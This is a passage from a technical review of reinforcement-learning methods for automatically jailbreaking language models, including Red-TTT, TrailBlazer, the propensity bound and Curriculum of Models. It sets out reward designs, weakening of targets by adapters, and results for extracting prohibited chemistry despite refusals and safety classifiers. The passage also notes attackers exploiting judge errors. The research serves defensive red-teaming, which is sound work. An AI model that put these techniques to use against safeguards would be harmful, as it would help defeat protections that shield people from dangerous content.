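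The collected prompts also helped defend larger models. After fine-tuning on prompts Active Attacks found on the 1.5-billion-parameter target, Llama-3.3-70B resisted 99.3% of attacks from all the methods tested, compared with 70.5% after fine-tuning on the GFlowNet's prompts. A model can reach such a figure by refusing harmless requests too. The six benchmarks Yun and colleagues used to check for side effects measure general ability, not this kind of refusal.

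The attacker in these experiments chose its own topics, and the small targets gave harmful responses fairly readily. Refusal training can only make successes rarer, so it can help an attacker that is stuck repeating one successful attack, but not one that has yet to succeed.

### Which parts of the training matter

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) varies one component at a time in a simpler attacker, whereas the methods above change several at once. A small neural network chooses one of five edits to a prompt template, such as shortening it or combining it with another, and a language model carries out the edit. The reward is based on the embedding similarity between the target's response and a reference answer from Vicuna. The graded reward is the similarity itself, and the yes-or-no reward is 1 when the similarity exceeds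 0.7.

| Target | Unaltered requests | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The paper's abstract attributes success mainly to graded rewards and long episodes, but the results only partly support this. On the two Llama models, the graded reward did better by about four points, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the other two models, the yes-or-no reward did clearly better. When the researchers added safety filters before and after the target, which made successes rarer, the graded reward did better in every combination. This fits the expectation that graded rewards help most when successes are rare. Without filters, even unaltered requests succeeded at least 13.8% of the time, so a yes-or-no reward already gave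 the attacker plenty to learn from.

On Qwen3-4B, the attacker trained with the yes-or-no reward reached a higher average similarity than the one trained with the graded reward (0.65 against 0.57), even though the graded reward was for similarity. So the graded reward's worse results on easier targets can't be explained only by similarity being a poor proxy for success, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest.

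The best episode length (the number of edits before the attacker starts afresh) also depended on the target. Long episodes helped on the Llama models, five edits worked best on Qwen, and the length hardly mattered on Tiny Aya. Training on 20 harmful questions worked better on all four models than training on 5 or on the full set of 520. Doubling the number of edits the attacker could choose from made it worse, because it had more options to learn about from the same number of attempts.

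The researchers compared PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the usual choice in earlier work, with DDQN, which learns to predict the value of each edit, and the two performed similarly. In this set-up, the reward, the episode length and the training questions mattered more than the learning algorithm. But both algorithms were training a tiny network to choose among a few edits, so the result may not carry over to methods that retrain a whole language model.

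A response counted as a success if it resembled the reference answer and contained no refusal words. No judge checked whether the responses were harmful, and the researchers acknowledge that some reference answers may themselves be refusals. The comparisons between settings are therefore more useful than the success rates.

### Partial credit without success

An attacker rewarded for partial progress may learn to make partial progress without ever breaking the target. Suppose breaking the target earns 1 point and breaking a weakened copy earns half a point. A strategy that breaks the copy 90% of the time but never breaks the target averages 0.45 points per attempt. A strategy that breaks the copy 40% of the time and the target 10% of the time averages 0.30, so training favours the first strategy even though only the second breaks the target.

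Lowering the credit for breaking the copy below 0.2 points would correct this example, because the second strategy would then earn more. But if that strategy broke the target only once in a thousand attempts, the credit would have to be below 0.002 points.

Even a credit this small dominates training under a group-relative update, because dividing by the standard deviation puts reward differences of any size on the same scale. If no attempt in a group of 64 breaks the target but half break the copy, that half gets an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, whether the credit is 0.5 points or 0.002. When only one attempt in a thousand breaks the target, nearly all groups contain no success, and the attacker learns from them only how to earn the credit.

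Beutel and colleagues' reward for unsafe content has a similar gap. It averages the test for the particular goal with a score from OpenAI's general moderation model, so a response that is offensive but ignores the goal can receive up to half the reward. Jailbreak-R1's third stage is stricter because it rewards diversity only when the judge accepts the response. Easy reward then comes only from the weakened targets, which become more like the original as training proceeds.

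Reinforcement learning has a known way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state $s$ a potential $\phi(s)$ that estimates how promising it is, and pay for the change at each step:

$$F=\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

An attacker that moves forward and then falls back loses the bonus it gained. If every episode ends at the same potential, the bonuses add up to the same total whatever the attacker does, so it can't raise its total reward through partial progress alone. But an attack that consists of a single prompt has no intermediate states, and the formula gives every prompt the same bonus. The guarantee therefore doesn't help Jailbreak-R1 or Auto-RT, whose partial credit can pull the attacker away from real successes. However, both were tested on unweakened targets, so their reported success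 rates contain no partial credit.

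## Red-TTT: updating the attacker during a single attack

An attacker like Jailbreak-R1 is trained in advance, and its weights stay the same during an attack, even if its first 100 prompts for a request fail. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker does better if it also trains during the attack, on the responses to its own prompts. Their method, Red-TTT, gets 120 attempts per request. They compared it with Best-of-N, which here draws 120 prompts from the same attacker without changing its weights.

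### Training on the test problem

Test-time training means updating a model's weights while it works on the problem it has to solve. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used it on open problems in mathematics, biology and programming. In each of 50 rounds, their model writes 512 solutions and trains on the scores. This adds up to 25,600 attempts per problem and costs about $500. In a contest to write fast code for a graphics chip, the model's program ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The trained model only has to solve this one problem, and most of its attempts can be bad as long as one sets a record.

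A jailbreak search also needs only one success, but Red-TTT has far fewer attempts in which to find it.

Red-TTT has at least one close precedent, although Hu and colleagues know of no earlier use of test-time training for jailbreaks. *VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also trains a small add-on to the attacker for one harmful request at a time and stops at the first success. Its training pulls the attacker back towards its original weights to keep the prompts varied and readable. Red-TTT has no such pull, and it favours the best prompt over a varied set.

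*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) adapts during the attack without further training. It uses ten add-ons prepared in advance, each for one style such as slang or role-play, and a bandit learns which style works on the target. The method can't develop new styles during the attack.

### One round

Red-TTT divides the 120 attempts into 15 rounds of eight. In each round, the attacker writes eight prompts, the target responds, and the program scores the responses. The program then makes one update to an adapter, a small set of weights added to the attacker, while the attacker's original weights stay fixed. The updated attacker writes the next eight prompts.

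The program also saves the best prompt from each round. Each update includes the two best saved prompts with their original scores, so a good prompt can still influence the attacker even if it doesn't write anything similar again. Reusing these prompts requires no further attempts. When the attack on a request ends, the program deletes the adapter and the saved prompts, and the next request starts with the original attacker.

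### The graded reward and the relevance check

With a yes-or-no reward, most rounds of eight would contain no success and teach the attacker nothing. Red-TTT therefore uses a graded reward:

$$r=\rho\,d+2p+0.3\,e$$

Here $p$ is the probability that HarmBench's classifier assigns to the response fulfilling the request, and $d$ is a StrongREJECT score for how specific and convincing the response is. The engagement score $e$ grows with the response's length. A refusal gets zero for both $d$ and $e$. All four quantities lie between 0 and 1.

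The factor $\rho$ checks relevance. An attacker could raise $d$ by asking for something harmless that the target answers at length, so $\rho$ compares the words of the prompt with those of the original request. If the request has ten content words, a prompt with at least three of them keeps its full StrongREJECT score, and a prompt with only one keeps a third of it.

This check compares only words, not their meaning. A prompt that encodes or translates the request may share no words with it and so lose the whole StrongREJECT part of its reward, even if the target answers in full. Such a prompt can still earn up to 2 points from the classifier, so the check discourages these techniques without ruling them out.

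### Favouring the best prompt over the average

The ordinary group-relative update makes every prompt with an above-average reward more likely. Red-TTT instead gives each of the $n$ prompts in the update the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta r_j}}-\frac1n$$

The first term, called a softmax, turns the rewards into shares that add up to 1. The second subtracts the share each prompt would get if all rewards were equal. The temperature parameter $\beta$ (strictly, an inverse temperature) controls how much of the total goes to the highest reward. The table shows the calculation for four invented rewards.

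| Reward | Share at $\beta=0.5$ | Advantage | Share at $\beta=5$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | −0.07 | 0.1% | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 20% | −0.05 | 0.4% | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 28% | +0.03 | 12% | −0.13 |
| 1.4 | 34% | +0.09 | 88% | +0.63 |

The average reward is 0.7. At the low setting, each prompt's advantage is roughly proportional to how far its reward is above or below this average, so the third prompt becomes more likely. At the high setting, the third prompt becomes less likely, even though its reward is well above average, because the fourth prompt's reward is higher.

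An update based on the average reward can make the best prompts rarer. Suppose 39% of an attacker's prompts get a refusal (reward 0), 60% get a vague answer (0.6) and 1% get a full answer (1.0). The average reward is 0.37, so the update favors prompts that get vague answers, which are much more common than those that get full ones. In a simple model of one large update, the share of prompts that get vague answers rises to 86%, while the share that get full answers falls to 0.7%. With exponential weighting at $\beta=10$, the share that get full answers rises to 1.4%.

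*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average-based update can fail in this way and that a high enough $\beta$ always makes the best option more likely. It also proves that raising $\beta$ beyond a certain point makes each improvement smaller. In the paper's test with 100 options, training started near an option worth 0.6 and reached the best one, worth 1.0, only when $\beta$ was 4 or more.

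Red-TTT raises $\beta$ in equal steps from round to round, so early updates draw on several prompts and later ones mostly on the best. The weighting affects only prompts the attacker has already written, and a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the attacker's output has an 8% chance of appearing in a round of eight.

### Results with 120 attempts

Hu and colleagues used the 200 standard HarmBench requests and three versions of the attacker, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first asks the model for a jailbreak. The second uses ReNeLLM, a published method that rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario such as an unfinished story. The third uses the trained attacker from Jailbreak-R1. The table shows the average success rate of the three versions.

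| Target | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | Best-of-N | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |
| Average | 8.5% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 55.9% | 72.4% |

Red-TTT did better than Best-of-N in all 12 combinations of attacker and target, by 9 to 23 percentage points. The Jailbreak-R1 attacker gained about 18 points on average, so training during the attack helps even an attacker that was trained in advance.

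Hu and colleagues also report that Red-TTT broke 23% to 69% of the requests on which Best-of-N had failed. This is weaker evidence, because a second run of Best-of-N would break some of them too. If each attempt on a request has a 0.5% chance of success, Best-of-N has a 55% chance of failing in 120 attempts, and after such a failure it has a 45% chance of succeeding in another 120.

A longer run on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. It used the attacker that simply asks for a jailbreak. Without updates, this attacker needed roughly 2,000 samples per request to match the success rate Red-TTT reached with 120, or about 17 times as many. Hu and colleagues don't claim that this ratio holds for other attackers or targets.

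### A judge that took no part in the training

HarmBench's classifier supplies most of the reward and also determines the final success rate, so the attacker may have learned to exploit its errors. To check this, Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rejudge the responses to the simplest attacker. The table shows averages across the four targets.

| Judge | Best-of-N | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 38.1% | 57.3% |
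| Gemini with the same instructions | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini with stricter instructions | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Red-TTT still leads, but by 9 or 7.5 points instead of 19. The ratio between the two methods changes less, from 1.5 to about 1.4. On GPT-OSS-20B, with the same instructions, Best-of-N's success rate falls from 27.5% to 3.5% and Red-TTT's from 47.5% to 7.5%. Best-of-N loses as large a share of its successes as Red-TTT, even though it never trains on the classifier, so most of the drop probably comes from picking the best of 120 responses with a judge that makes mistakes. On the other three targets, Red-TTT loses a somewhat larger share than Best-of-N, which suggests that it learned to exploit the classifier a little.

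The prompts are fairly specific to one target. Red-TTT's prompts developed on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 29.0% of requests on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 24.5% for the Best-of-N prompts, and both sets succeeded on only 7.5% on GPT-OSS-20B. Each of three filters that screen prompts before they reach the target lowered both methods' success rates by similar amounts, and Red-TTT stayed about 13 percentage points ahead.

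### Which parts matter

Hu and colleagues changed one part of Red-TTT at a time, again with the simplest attacker on Llama-3-8B.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66% |
| Four saved prompts per update instead of two | 56% |
| No engagement score | 54% |
| Ordinary group-relative update | 50% |
| 30 rounds of four prompts | 50% |
| Best-of-N, no training | 49% |
| Three rounds of 40 prompts | 46% |
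| No saved prompts | 46% |
| No classifier score | 46% |

Most of the changes remove the whole gain, so adding training to an attack is not enough to make it better than sampling. Penalising drift from the original attacker was worse still and produced no successes. Oddly, saving four prompts instead of two lowers the score by ten points, which suggests that the settings closely suit this particular test. But the method also produced gains in the other 11 combinations. Hu and colleagues did not test a version without the relevance check.

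### What the 120 attempts leave out

The budget counts only the prompts that the attacker writes and sends. It excludes the classifier's verdicts and the 15 weight updates, which run on the attacker's own hardware. It also excludes the queries for StrongREJECT scores, in which the program asks the target to rate each response it has just written. A service that charges or limits users by query would therefore count about 240 queries per request. Giving Best-of-N 240 attempts would be fairer, but it would probably not close the gap on Llama-3-8B, where Best-of-N needed about 2,000 attempts.

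Some of Red-TTT's improvement over Best-of-N comes from overcoming the attacker's own safety training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes refuses to write a jailbreak, and Best-of-N wastes attempts on these refusals. Hu and colleagues describe two requests on which the attacker began by refusing and all 120 Best-of-N attempts against GPT-4.1-mini failed. On one, Red-TTT moved on to off-topic prompts, first succeeded in the fifth round and succeeded with half its prompts by the seventh. On the other, the attacker kept refusing for several rounds and first succeeded in the eighth, with a fictional framing. An attacker that never refuses would make Best-of-N stronger, but the gains with Jailbreak-R1, which had already been trained to write attacks, suggest that Red-TTT would keep much of its advantage.

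PAIR and TAP both rely on the attacker model to work out from earlier responses what to change, and here that model was small, with 7 billion parameters. Both attacks did far worse than independent samples from the same model, probably because it got stuck revising bad prompts. Their low scores therefore don't show that putting feedback in the attacker's context is useless. In another test, with different requests and a different judge, PAIR succeeded on 46.8% of requests on GPT-OSS-20B within 50 queries.

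### TrailBlazer: learning which past attempts to use

That figure comes from *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, February 2026). TrailBlazer keeps the attacker's weights fixed during an attack but trains it in advance to use the attack's history. Like the attacker that Mohammedalamen and colleagues studied, this one uses a small neural network to choose among five ways to rewrite a prompt template, and GPT-3.5 Turbo carries out the rewrite. The design comes from RLbreaker, an earlier attack whose network receives only the current prompt.

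TrailBlazer's network also receives records of up to five earlier attempts. Each record contains the prompt's embedding, the rewrite used, the reward and four simple features of the response, including whether it was a refusal. An attention mechanism, which language models use to relate words to each other, compares the current prompt with each record and assigns weights that add up to 1. The network then uses the weighted average of the records. For example, if a similar prompt failed after shortening, the network can give that attempt a high weight and choose a different rewrite.

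Yoon and colleagues trained a separate network for each target on 364 requests and tested it on 156 others, with up to 50 queries per request and GPT-4o as judge.

| Version | Llama-3.2-11B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker, no history | 37.2% | 4.5% |
| History without attention | 60.3% | 74.8% |
| History with attention | 95.5% | 85.3% |

With a single past attempt, where attention has no effect, the attacker reached 65.4% on Llama-3.2-11B. This is about the same as with five past attempts and no attention, so the older attempts apparently helped only when the network could weight them.

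The success rates depend heavily on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, TrailBlazer's rate falls to 62.2% on Llama-3.2-11B and 21.8% on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen3-14B it falls from 96.8% to 58.3%, only six points above RLbreaker. A network trained on Llama-3.2-11B succeeds on 1.3% of requests against GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B reaches 93.6% against Llama-3.2-11B.

TrailBlazer shows that an attacker can gain a lot from feedback without changing its weights during the attack, if it has already learned how to use it. On HarmBench requests, TrailBlazer succeeded 54.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B within 50 queries, and Red-TTT averaged 63.2% within 120. We can't tell from these figures which approach uses its queries better, because the two papers used different judges and TrailBlazer's 50 queries exclude those used to train it against the same target.

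## Curriculum of Models: training against weakened versions of the target

Red-TTT and TrailBlazer learn from the target's responses, so they need some responses to score better than others. On some requests, an attacker can send thousands of prompts without success. Two methods address this problem by using a weakened version of the target that refuses less often. The propensity bound uses the weakened version's answers to estimate how close the original target is to giving them. Curriculum of Models trains the attacker against the weakened version and then restores the target's refusals in steps.

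### Transluce's investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained attackers, which they call investigators, to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour, such as a hallucination or a harmful response. Transluce, a non-profit research lab where some of them work, later trained investigators with reinforcement learning.

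In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025), Transluce searched open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families for harmful behaviour that an ordinary user might run into. According to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. Schwettmann (2025) explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the reward was very sparse because such behaviours are so rare. Transluce therefore sampled responses from a separate "proposal" model to get a smoother reward.

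In September 2025, Transluce applied the method to jailbreaks, training a single attacker on 48 prohibited chemistry tasks at once. Burzyński and colleagues describe the study as testing the propensity bound and black-box training, which uses only the target's responses. The study also considered combining the rewards from several targets. Each training step covered eight tasks with 128 prompts per task, or 1,024 attempts.

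### Deriving the propensity bound

If the target almost never answers a prompt, sampling its responses can't show how close the prompt is to working. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the observed average is then almost always 0, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

Importance sampling takes samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the difference. Let $p_M(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original target gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the weakened version gives it. The judge's score $S$ now runs from −100 for a worthless response to 0 for a perfect one, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets its weight. The attacker should make this quantity large:

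$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_M}\big[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\big]$$

A perfect response contributes 1 to the average. With $\lambda=1.1$, the value that Burzyński and colleagues chose, the next-best score of −17 contributes less than a hundred-millionth. $Z$ is therefore close to the probability of a perfect response. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives the same quantity as an average over the weakened version's responses:

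$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p_M(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\right]$$

This is exact as long as the weakened version can produce every response that the original can. But the ratio can vary over many orders of magnitude, so a few samples would dominate the average. Taking logarithms tames it. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

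$$\log Z(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\lambda S(x,y)+\log p_M(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the propensity bound, or PRBO. To train the attacker, the program samples one response from the weakened version and uses the bracketed expression as the reward.

An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. The original target gives full answer A with probability 8 in a million, gives full answer B with probability 2 in a million, and otherwise refuses. The table compares three weakened versions, with $\lambda=1.1$.

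| Answer A | Answer B | Refusal | Bound | Bound as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | −11.5 | 10 in a million |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | −11.7 | 8 in a million |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | −30.9 | 4 in 100 trillion |

The bound is exact when the weakened version gives A and B in the same proportions as the original. A different mix loosens the bound only slightly, but refusals loosen it a great deal because each one adds about −110 to the average of the logarithms.

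Like GCG's loss, the reward reflects progress that sampling can't detect. If a change to the prompt makes the original target ten times more likely to give these answers, the reward rises by 2.3. Unlike GCG's loss, which covers only one fixed opening, the propensity bound covers whole answers that a judge has scored.

The bound also fixes a weakness of Auto-RT, which rewards the attacker for breaking a weakened version of the target even when that brings it no closer to breaking the target itself. With the bound, a prompt that works only on the weakened version gets a large negative correction. The attacker can still raise its reward by making the weakened version refuse less, which tightens the bound without changing the target's behaviour, but its average reward can be high only if the target is likely to answer.

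Transluce's September study added a second version of the reward, which also samples a response $y_p$ from the original target:

$$R(x)=\max\big\{R_{\text{PRBO}},\ \lambda S(x,y_p)\big\}-\log 2$$

The two samples give two estimates of $Z$, and their average is at least half the larger one, so the formula subtracts $\log 2$. Once a prompt works on the original target, the target's own response receives nearly the full reward with no correction. The $\log 2$ has no effect under a group-relative update, because it lowers every reward in the group equally.

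### Restoring the refusals in steps

In October 2026, Burzyński and colleagues proposed Curriculum of Models, which needs no probabilities. They first fine-tune an adapter that makes the target rarely refuse. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the adapter's change to them, version $k$ of the target has the weights

$$W_k=W_0+\frac{k}{K}\,\Delta W,\qquad k=K,\,K-1,\dots,0$$

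With $K=5$, the adapter's strength goes from 100% to 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%, which is the original target. The intermediate versions need no separate training. In a test on a Gemma model, the refusal rate rose smoothly as the strength fell.

In each training step, the attacker writes 64 prompts for one task, and the current version of the target responds once to each. The judge scores each response from 0 to 100, and a group-relative update changes the attacker's weights. If the group's mean score is 60 or higher, training moves to the next version of the target. In a typical run, the mean score drops after each change of version and then recovers, and it climbs well above 60 against the original target.

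While the attacker is training on the original target, it gets no partial credit for breaking a weakened copy. It also cannot keep collecting easy rewards from a weakened copy, because the copy is removed once the attacker's mean score on it is high.

A response scores 0 unless it is on topic and describes real chemistry. If it does both, it earns a sixth of the full score for each of six criteria for practical detail that it meets, and it counts as a success only if it meets all six. The attacker also gets nothing for a prompt that asks for fiction or already contains part of the answer.

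### Hard tasks, one at a time

In the main experiment, Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate Qwen3.5-9B attacker for each task. The targets were Google's Gemma 4 31B, with and without written reasoning, and OpenAI's 2025 open model GPT-OSS-120B. For each target, they picked four tasks on which about 5,100 attempts against the original model had all failed. On these tasks, the fully weakened version had at least one success in 16 attempts 89% of the time or more.

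They compared the curriculum with the propensity bound and with direct training, which uses the original target from the start. The table gives the success rate per attempt against the original target, averaged over three training runs. Tasks are ordered by the curriculum's success rate.

| Target | Curriculum of Models | Propensity bound | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4%, 0.9%, 11.5%, 50.1% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 9.8% | 0% on all four |
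| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 0.3%, 5%, 11%, 34% | 0% on all four | 0% on all four |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.4%, 32.6%, 59.2%, 61.1% | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 16.0%, 0% |

The curriculum had the highest average in all twelve settings. Every run against GPT-OSS-120B found successful prompts, but some runs against Gemma found none, and three of the eight averages were below 1%.

These low figures partly reflect the strict scoring. On the Gemma task with a 0.4% success rate, 79% of attempts drew a response that met at least four of the six criteria, and 19% met at least five. So the attacker had mostly overcome the refusals, but the answers were incomplete.

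A run of 400 steps uses 25,600 attempts and costs about $50, so it should again be compared with repeated sampling. Before this training, the attacker had no success in 5,100 attempts, which means its success rate was probably below 0.06%. At that rate, up to about 15 of 25,600 independent attempts would be expected to succeed. Sampling alone might therefore have found a single working prompt, but it would not have produced an attacker that succeeds on a quarter to three-fifths of its attempts, as the curriculum did on GPT-OSS-120B.

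The choice of tasks put direct training at a disadvantage. Qwen3.5-9B often refuses to write jailbreaks, so direct training began with a copy that the researchers lightly fine-tuned not to refuse. They also used this copy to pick the tasks, so direct training started on tasks where its own attacker had never fully succeeded.

On easier tasks, the curriculum's advantage largely disappears. The researchers also trained attackers against GPT-OSS-120B on the four tasks they had picked for Gemma. On three of them, direct training succeeded on 86%, 89% and 91% of attempts, slightly more than the curriculum's 81%, 88% and 88%. On the fourth, direct training failed in every run, while the curriculum reached 71%. When successes are common enough to learn from, the curriculum seems to add little except protection against runs that never start learning.

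### Training on several tasks together

Burzyński and colleagues also trained single attackers on several tasks at once, as Transluce had. They dropped one of the 48 tasks because even the weakened Gemma gave no high-scoring answers to it, and split the other 47 at random into 8 for training and 39 for testing. In the curriculum, each task had its own version of the target and advanced at its own pace. The table shows the average success rate per attempt on the 39 test tasks.

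| Target | Curriculum of Models | Propensity bound | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.2% | 60.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.3% | 62.8% | 56.4% |

The propensity bound did best on both targets, though it had nearly always failed on single tasks. On Gemma, two of the three direct runs had almost no success, so the third must account for nearly all of the 7.0%. On GPT-OSS-120B, direct training did about as well as the curriculum without any weakened model.

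Transluce had suggested that joint training succeeds because related tasks can form a natural curriculum, without anyone arranging their order, if some are easier than others. Suppose an attacker trains on three tasks and starts with success rates of 20%, 1% and 0.01%. On the hardest task, 99.4% of groups of 64 contain no success, while on the easiest nearly every group contains several. If the prompts that work on the easiest task use a framing that also helps elsewhere, the success rate on the 1% task might rise to 5%, and its share of groups without a success would fall from 53% to 4%. What the attacker learns from those groups may then help with the hardest task.

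The results fit this idea. Direct training on GPT-OSS-120B failed on three of the four hard tasks when given only one task, but did well when given eight. Joint direct training was also much less reliable on Gemma, which had fewer easy tasks.

However, the 39 test tasks include many that GPT-OSS-120B answered before any reinforcement learning, so a 56.4% average over them is much easier to reach than the same average on the four hard tasks. Joint training also used 256 attempts per step instead of 64. A proper test would train one attacker on hard tasks alone and another on the same hard tasks plus some easy ones, with the same number of attempts for each attacker.

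### Why the propensity bound failed on single tasks

Burzyński and colleagues were surprised by the contrast and looked for its cause. Only direct training had started from the attacker fine-tuned not to refuse. With the other two methods, the attacker had to learn during training to stop refusing. In 40 of 48 single-task runs with the propensity bound, it never did, and none of those 40 produced a success. In joint training, it soon stopped refusing in every run.

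Removing the refusals in advance didn't solve the problem. On a GPT-OSS-120B task where the curriculum averaged 61.1%, the researchers repeated the training with the fine-tuned attacker. One of three runs reached a success rate of 7.8%, and the other two stayed at 0. They also tried groups of 256 prompts, to match the number of attempts per step in joint training. All three attackers still refused at least 97% of the time, although these runs lasted only 100 or 200 steps instead of 400.

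Many of the failed attackers got some technical content out of the target. On three of the four GPT-OSS-120B tasks, at least 86% of attempts with the propensity bound met one or more of the six criteria, but at most 0.1% met all six. In one example from the researchers, even an attacker's refusal got a response with a perfect score when it was sent to the target as a prompt.

The correction for probability may favour incomplete answers, because it adds up over every token of the response and can grow as large as the judge's whole scale. If each token of a complete 500-token answer is 15% less likely under the original target than under the weakened version, the correction is about −81. A vague answer that meets two criteria gets −67 from the judge, or −74 after multiplying by $\lambda$. If both versions are equally likely to give the vague answer, it has no correction, and its total is higher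 than the complete answer's.

Transluce's implementation limited the correction to 64 tokens. In this example, that would reduce it to about −10, and the complete answer would score higher. Burzyński and colleagues counted all the tokens and don't report testing the limit. But they did the same in joint training, where the propensity bound worked well, so the missing limit can't be the full explanation.

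Their version also differed in how it made the target more compliant. Transluce had supplied the start of the target's reasoning, whereas Burzyński and colleagues used the fine-tuned adapter. To choose settings, they tried 17 combinations on a separate Gemma task, apparently with one run each. One combination succeeded on 19.9% of attempts, another on 0.8%, and the rest on none. They used the best one in the main experiment, but a single good run may have been luck. The single-task results are therefore better evidence of how hard the propensity bound is to tune than of what it could do with the right settings.

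### How large the steps can be

Curriculum of Models was less sensitive to its settings. Burzyński and colleagues varied three of them on the same Gemma task, with three runs for each value:

- **Number of steps.** With two steps, at adapter strengths of 100%, 50% and 0, all three runs reached the original target and failed there. Five steps gave consistently high scores, and ten did no better.
- **Score needed to advance.** With a threshold of 20, one run failed before it reached the original target. Any threshold from 40 to 90 worked, but 90 took nearly twice as long as 60.
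- **Penalty for drifting from the original attacker.** Strengths from 0 to 1 gave similar scores. At 2, two runs failed before reaching the original target. Without any penalty, two of three attackers narrowed to almost no variety in their prompts, though they still scored well.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* may explain why two steps are too few. It blends a model with a copy whose refusals have been suppressed, and finds that the log probability of compliance is roughly linear in the blend ratio. Each equal step toward the original model would then divide the success rate by the same factor.

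Suppose a prompt succeeds 90% of the time on the fully weakened version and once in 100,000 tries on the original, a 90,000-fold difference. If the curriculum covers this difference in two equal steps, each step divides the success rate by 300. With five equal steps, each divides it by about 10. An attacker trained to a 60% success rate would fall to 0.2% after one of the larger steps, and 88% of its groups of 64 would contain no success. After one of the smaller steps, it would fall to about 6%, and fewer than 2% of groups would contain no success.

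This assumes that improvements on one version carry over to the next. The straight line also comes from a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and from blending the two models' outputs instead of their weights, so it may not hold exactly for these targets. Still, it matches the finding that five steps are enough and ten bring no further gain.

### What the judges agree on

GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in all of these experiments, including those where it was also the target. To see how much this mattered, Burzyński and colleagues had five other models rescore 1,024 responses. The other judges' verdicts on whether a response was a success matched GPT-OSS-120B's in 77.7% to 89.6% of cases. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses twice, its two verdicts matched 92.9% of the time.

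These figures are less reassuring than they look because half of the responses came from Gemma, where few attempts succeeded, and half from GPT-OSS-120B, where most did. Going by the reported success rates, a rule that marked every Gemma response a failure and every GPT-OSS-120B response a success would agree with the judge about 85% of the time.

Most of the other judges passed more of Gemma's responses than GPT-OSS-120B did, so the low success rates on Gemma are probably not inflated. All five passed fewer of GPT-OSS-120B's own responses than it did, perhaps because models tend to favour their own writing. Burzyński and colleagues advise treating the success rates on that target as upper estimates. The strictest judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, usually objected that the chemistry was not authentic. The researchers say that human experts would probably be needed for confidence in the verdicts.

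### Access to the target's weights

Curriculum of Models requires the target's weights, because the adapter changes them. The propensity bound requires a more compliant version of the target and the probability that the original would give a particular response. A developer has access to all of this for its own models, but an outsider attacking a commercial service usually doesn't. Burzyński and colleagues used only one attacker model and only single prompts, not longer conversations. The attackers they inspected converged on similar prompts that give the target an expert role.

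A target can be weakened without fine-tuning or access to its internals. *BLOOM-WILT* describes a method that does this to find rare misbehaviour in conversations. The method openly asks the target for the behaviour, then uses the resulting word choices to steer the target's sampling in an ordinary conversation. A second model revises its side of the conversation after each round of scoring. The method outperformed a baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of target and behaviour. But it may not carry over to jailbreaks, because a model that refuses an open request for prohibited chemistry may provide few useful word choices for steering.

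## Search with one yes-or-no answer per query

Attack methods such as PAIR and Red-TTT work without the target's weights, but they need to read its responses. Some commercial services reveal less because they screen conversations with a separate safeguard model, called a classifier, which blocks anything it flags as harmful. When the classifier blocks a prompt, the attacker sees neither an answer nor a refusal from the target. Each query returns only one bit of feedback, which is whether the prompt was blocked.

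### What a comparison costs

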